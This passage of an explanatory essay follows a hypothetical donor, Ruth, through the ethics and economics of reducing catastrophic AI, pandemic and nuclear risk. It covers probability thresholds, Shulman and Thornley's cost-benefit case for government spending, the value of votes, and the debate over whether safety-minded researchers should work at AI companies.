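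Under recklessness, any chance of an infinite reward beats every finite reward. Timidity usually requires extreme caution, and it can make today's best choice depend on events in distant parts of the universe that nobody can influence. If people who are unsure which view is right handle that doubt by calculating expected value, giving recklessness any credence at all makes them reckless. Russell examines two arguments for fanaticism and finds neither persuasive, but also finds every consistent alternative very strange.

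Another approach is to ignore chances below some threshold. In the 18th century, the mathematician Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, and Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768. But if a seatbelt halves the risk of dying on a 10-kilometre drive, it lowers that risk by about 1 in 74 million, based on the earlier figure for car travel. Anyone who applied either threshold to each drive would never wear one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that it is hard to find a view that dismisses the main projects for protecting the far future without also dismissing seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

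The comparison with seatbelts is imperfect because Ruth's gift has about one chance in 33 billion of preventing extinction, which is hundreds of times smaller than the benefit of wearing a seatbelt on one drive. That benefit also adds up over a lifetime of journeys, whereas Ruth's lifetime of gifts would still have only about one chance in a billion of preventing extinction. Kosonen responds by considering what all the donors achieve together. On her figure, the $1.85 billion expected in 2026 would lower the risk by about 1 in 54,000, which exceeds Condorcet's threshold but not Buffon's. Ten years at that rate would exceed both. The result depends on how many people and years she groups together, and no grouping is obviously right.

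Ruth can act without settling this. The chance of an AI catastrophe may be several percent, though her share in preventing it is tiny. If she counts only people now alive, the benefit can't exceed eight billion lives, so nobody can keep claiming higher stakes. Her gift is then worth 0.24 lives. If she counts 10,000 trillion future people, the gift is worth 300,000 lives, and almost any sacrifice seems justified. She could give for the sake of people now alive and treat any benefit to the far future as a bonus.

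### Decisions that governments make

A few governments and companies control most of what happens with AI and nuclear weapons, but governments answer partly to voters. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman, the researcher who criticised Grilo's estimate, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary self-interest gives voters reason to want far more public spending on prevention. They use standard cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

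They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 percent for an AI catastrophe, 3 percent for an engineered pandemic and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of at least 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, out of fewer than nine billion. An average American's chance of dying in one within ten years is therefore:

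5/9 × 1.85% = about 1%

That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They then describe a ten-year programme that includes vaccine research, better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, taking American missiles off high alert, and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points:

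0.055% (fall in each American's risk) × 330 million = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

The $7 million figure is the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range for the value of a life. The last line discounts the benefit by 7 percent a year, as if it all arrived after ten years. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, including a 0.5-point fall in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

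The estimated fall in risk is the weakest number. The paper asks readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This explains the claim but provides no evidence for it. On the cautious assumptions, the programme would lose money if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. The paper also assumes that every full-scale nuclear war would kill at least five billion people, which matches only the most pessimistic research on nuclear winter.

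Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley itemise roughly $320 billion of spending, including up to $10 billion each for nuclear and AI work. On the same cautious assumptions, that $20 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by about 0.003 percentage points, or one chance in 32,000. This claim is much easier to believe than the one for the whole programme. But private funders already expect to give more to AI safety in 2026 than the $1 billion a year in this budget, so extra public money for research may achieve less than it once would have. Governments can still do things that donors can't, such as inspecting companies.

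Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion with an economic model of a planner who acts for all of humanity. In the model, even a small chance of an AI catastrophe justifies heavy spending on safety, and in some cases the planner would rather not develop the technology at all. The planner might choose to develop it in those cases if people's welfare keeps rising without limit as they get richer, but would still pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

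For Ruth, the programme would be a bargain if everyone paid. An equal share of $400 billion is about $121 per American a year, or $364 for her family. Each family member's risk would fall by 55 micromorts a year, at about $2.20 per micromort. If she paid the $364 alone, their risk would hardly change. Shulman and Thornley call this a collective action problem, because it is in few people's interest to work for a safer world even though most would benefit from one. Political support largely avoids the problem, because asking for the programme takes Ruth very little effort and she would pay her share only if other taxpayers paid theirs.

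### Uncertain forecasts and harmful help

Uncertainty about the size of a risk is no reason to treat it as small, though some people do nothing because the forecasts disagree so much. Suppose Ruth thinks the yearly risk of a nuclear catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.05 or 1 percent. She should use the average, 0.525 percent, which is about ten times the lower estimate. If she does nothing until the experts agree, she will be acting as though the risk were zero, which is a more confident forecast than almost any of theirs.

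Not knowing whether an action would help is a better reason to hold back. Nuclear specialists disagree, for example, about whether the United States should put a nuclear-armed cruise missile on ships and submarines. Some think it would make escalation more likely, because an enemy couldn't tell whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Others think it would deter Russia from using its smaller nuclear weapons. If Ruth campaigned on either side after reading one article, she could easily make things worse. Shulman and Thornley recommend nuclear measures themselves, but acknowledge that experts disagree about the effects.

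That is a reason to choose carefully, or to leave the choice to people who know the subject. Ruth could support ideas that many specialists favour, such as the crisis communications network, or give to a fund whose staff compare projects full time. She could also do a group's accounts, which doesn't require a view on cruise missiles.

### How much anyone owes

Even if helping does good, people may feel that nobody has to devote their life to remote dangers. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable importance. Taken literally, this could require nearly all of Ruth's savings and evenings. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler later argued that people may give their own projects and the people they love more weight than an impartial observer would.

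Scheffler's view fits how most people live, but the extra weight it allows would have to be very large to justify giving nothing. If a life is valued at $10 million, $3,000 is worth 0.0003 of a life to Ruth's family. On Kosonen's figure, giving that money away saves 0.24 lives. Ruth would have to count her family's interests about 800 times as heavily as those of strangers before keeping the money was the better choice.

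But nearly the same calculation applies to the next $3,000, and the one after that. A government eventually runs out of good projects. Shulman and Thornley think cost-benefit analysis would lead it to fund most of the best ones, and that going much further would burden people heavily for little extra safety. A government that tried to reduce every possible existential risk might have to cut pensions and medical care, and voters would remove it from office. Ruth's giving is too small to use up the good projects, so any limit on what she owes has to depend on her own life or on what is fair.

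One idea of fairness is that each person owes only what they would have to pay if everybody helped. Shulman and Thornley's $20 billion for nuclear and AI work comes to about $6 per American a year. If only one person in a hundred paid, each would have to pay about $600. On this view Ruth's $3,000 is already generous, though the calculation won't satisfy people who want to do the most good. A fixed yearly limit is a practical compromise. Each January she could settle on $3,000 and five hours a week, then stop asking herself whether every restaurant meal is justified.

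### What a non-specialist can do

Ruth can help in several ways without knowing much about missiles or machine learning. The evidence that each way works is uneven.

| Route | Cost to Ruth | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Give money | $3,000 a year | Cost estimates that rest heavily on judgment |
| Keep a group's accounts | 250 hours a year | Saves the group about $10,000 a year |
| Vote | About an hour | Depends on how close the election is |
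| Write to representatives | An evening | Little direct evidence |
| Change career | Years, and perhaps lower pay | Individual successes, but no reliable average |

A vote can be surprisingly valuable. Lowering the chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives in expectation. Suppose Ruth's vote has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding a national election, and one candidate is ten percentage points more likely to fund Shulman and Thornley's programme. Her vote then saves:

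1/10 million × 10% × 5 million = 0.05 lives

At $12,500 a life, that equals a gift of $625. If she lives in a state that one party always wins, the chance might be a thousand times smaller, and her vote would be worth about 60 cents. Candidates also seldom differ clearly on these subjects.

Letters to representatives could help create that difference, though a specific request is probably more useful than a general expression of fear. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) suggests that companies should disclose how quickly their AI is improving, report accidents and near misses, and let outsiders check whether they follow adequate safety plans. Benton also points out that companies could break competition law if they agreed to slow down. Ruth could ask her senators to allow such agreements, which would need no new spending.

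Public pressure has had some success. Campaigners helped bring about a 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons and won the Nobel Peace Prize, although no nuclear-armed state has joined. Opinion can also shift with a little prompting. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 percent of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly causes it, rising to 50 percent when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences. Survey answers are much easier to change than votes, but the shift suggests that many people have not thought about the subject.

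A career can have a much larger effect. In 1981 Franklin Miller, a young official at the US Defense Department, helped discover that American nuclear war plans called for far more destruction than the official guidance did. In a second review seven years later, he found so much duplication that he concluded the country could halve its stated requirement for strategic weapons. His work probably contributed to the large cuts of the 1990s. But people remember Miller because he succeeded, and many capable officials spend decades in government without such an opportunity. Ruth is 38 and has no security background, so bookkeeping for a small organisation is a more realistic move.

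### Whether to work at an AI company

People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about whether to work for the companies that might cause one. The argument became much more public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned about the whole industry. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

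A month later, Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged researchers who put safety first to leave AI companies. Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, says he used to dismiss warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He thinks safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He grants that employees have information and resources that outsiders lack. Bengio runs a non-profit that is building a safer kind of AI and wants to hire these researchers, so his advice also serves his own project.

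The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the opposite choice in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explains that he joined Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its AI, Claude, should behave. He joined even though he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and believes that a wiser world would not allow any company to build superintelligence yet.

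One objection is that nobody should work for a company that does more harm than good. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, for example by testing for dangers and supporting regulation, but he thinks a particular job there could be worth doing even if it didn't. Some critics say that outsiders are better placed to restrain the companies. He replies that any pause would also need safety research to make use of the time. He admits that a salary, shares and like-minded colleagues could distort his judgment, and says he will try to manage his finances so that he can afford to leave.

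The disagreement is largely about what would happen if safety-minded staff left. Bengio expects them to achieve more elsewhere, while Carlsmith thinks the industry would be worse without Anthropic. Nobody can observe both outcomes. The July 2026 break-in supports Bengio's claim that existing safety work is inadequate, but it doesn't show that the companies would be safer with fewer people doing that work. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for the independent evaluator METR, describes former colleagues as caught between taking part in enormous harm and giving up their places to less careful people. Moving to an evaluator avoids part of this dilemma, although evaluators depend on companies for access to the systems being built.

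Employees sometimes have influence. According to *What should you do next?*, an 80,000 Hours page aimed at OpenAI staff, the company made clarifications and commitments because employees objected to its political activities. That is a much smaller result than slowing the development of a new model.

Whether to work at a frontier AI company may depend more on the job than on the company. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives its recommendation as "it's complicated". The organisation thinks some safety, security and policy jobs are among the most useful anywhere, but that most other jobs mainly help a company grow and build powerful AI sooner. The guide was last substantially updated in August 2024, before the recent incidents, which if anything strengthen its warnings.

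80,000 Hours also doubts the common excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. The person a company hires is probably better at the job than the next candidate, and so would do more harm if the job is harmful. The company also gets more done when more good people apply.

If Anthropic offered Ruth a job in its accounts department, Carlsmith's reasons would hardly apply to her, because she would have no special influence over safety. She could give away part of a higher salary, but her daily work would help the company expand. She could use the same skills to keep the books for an independent evaluator, without that drawback.
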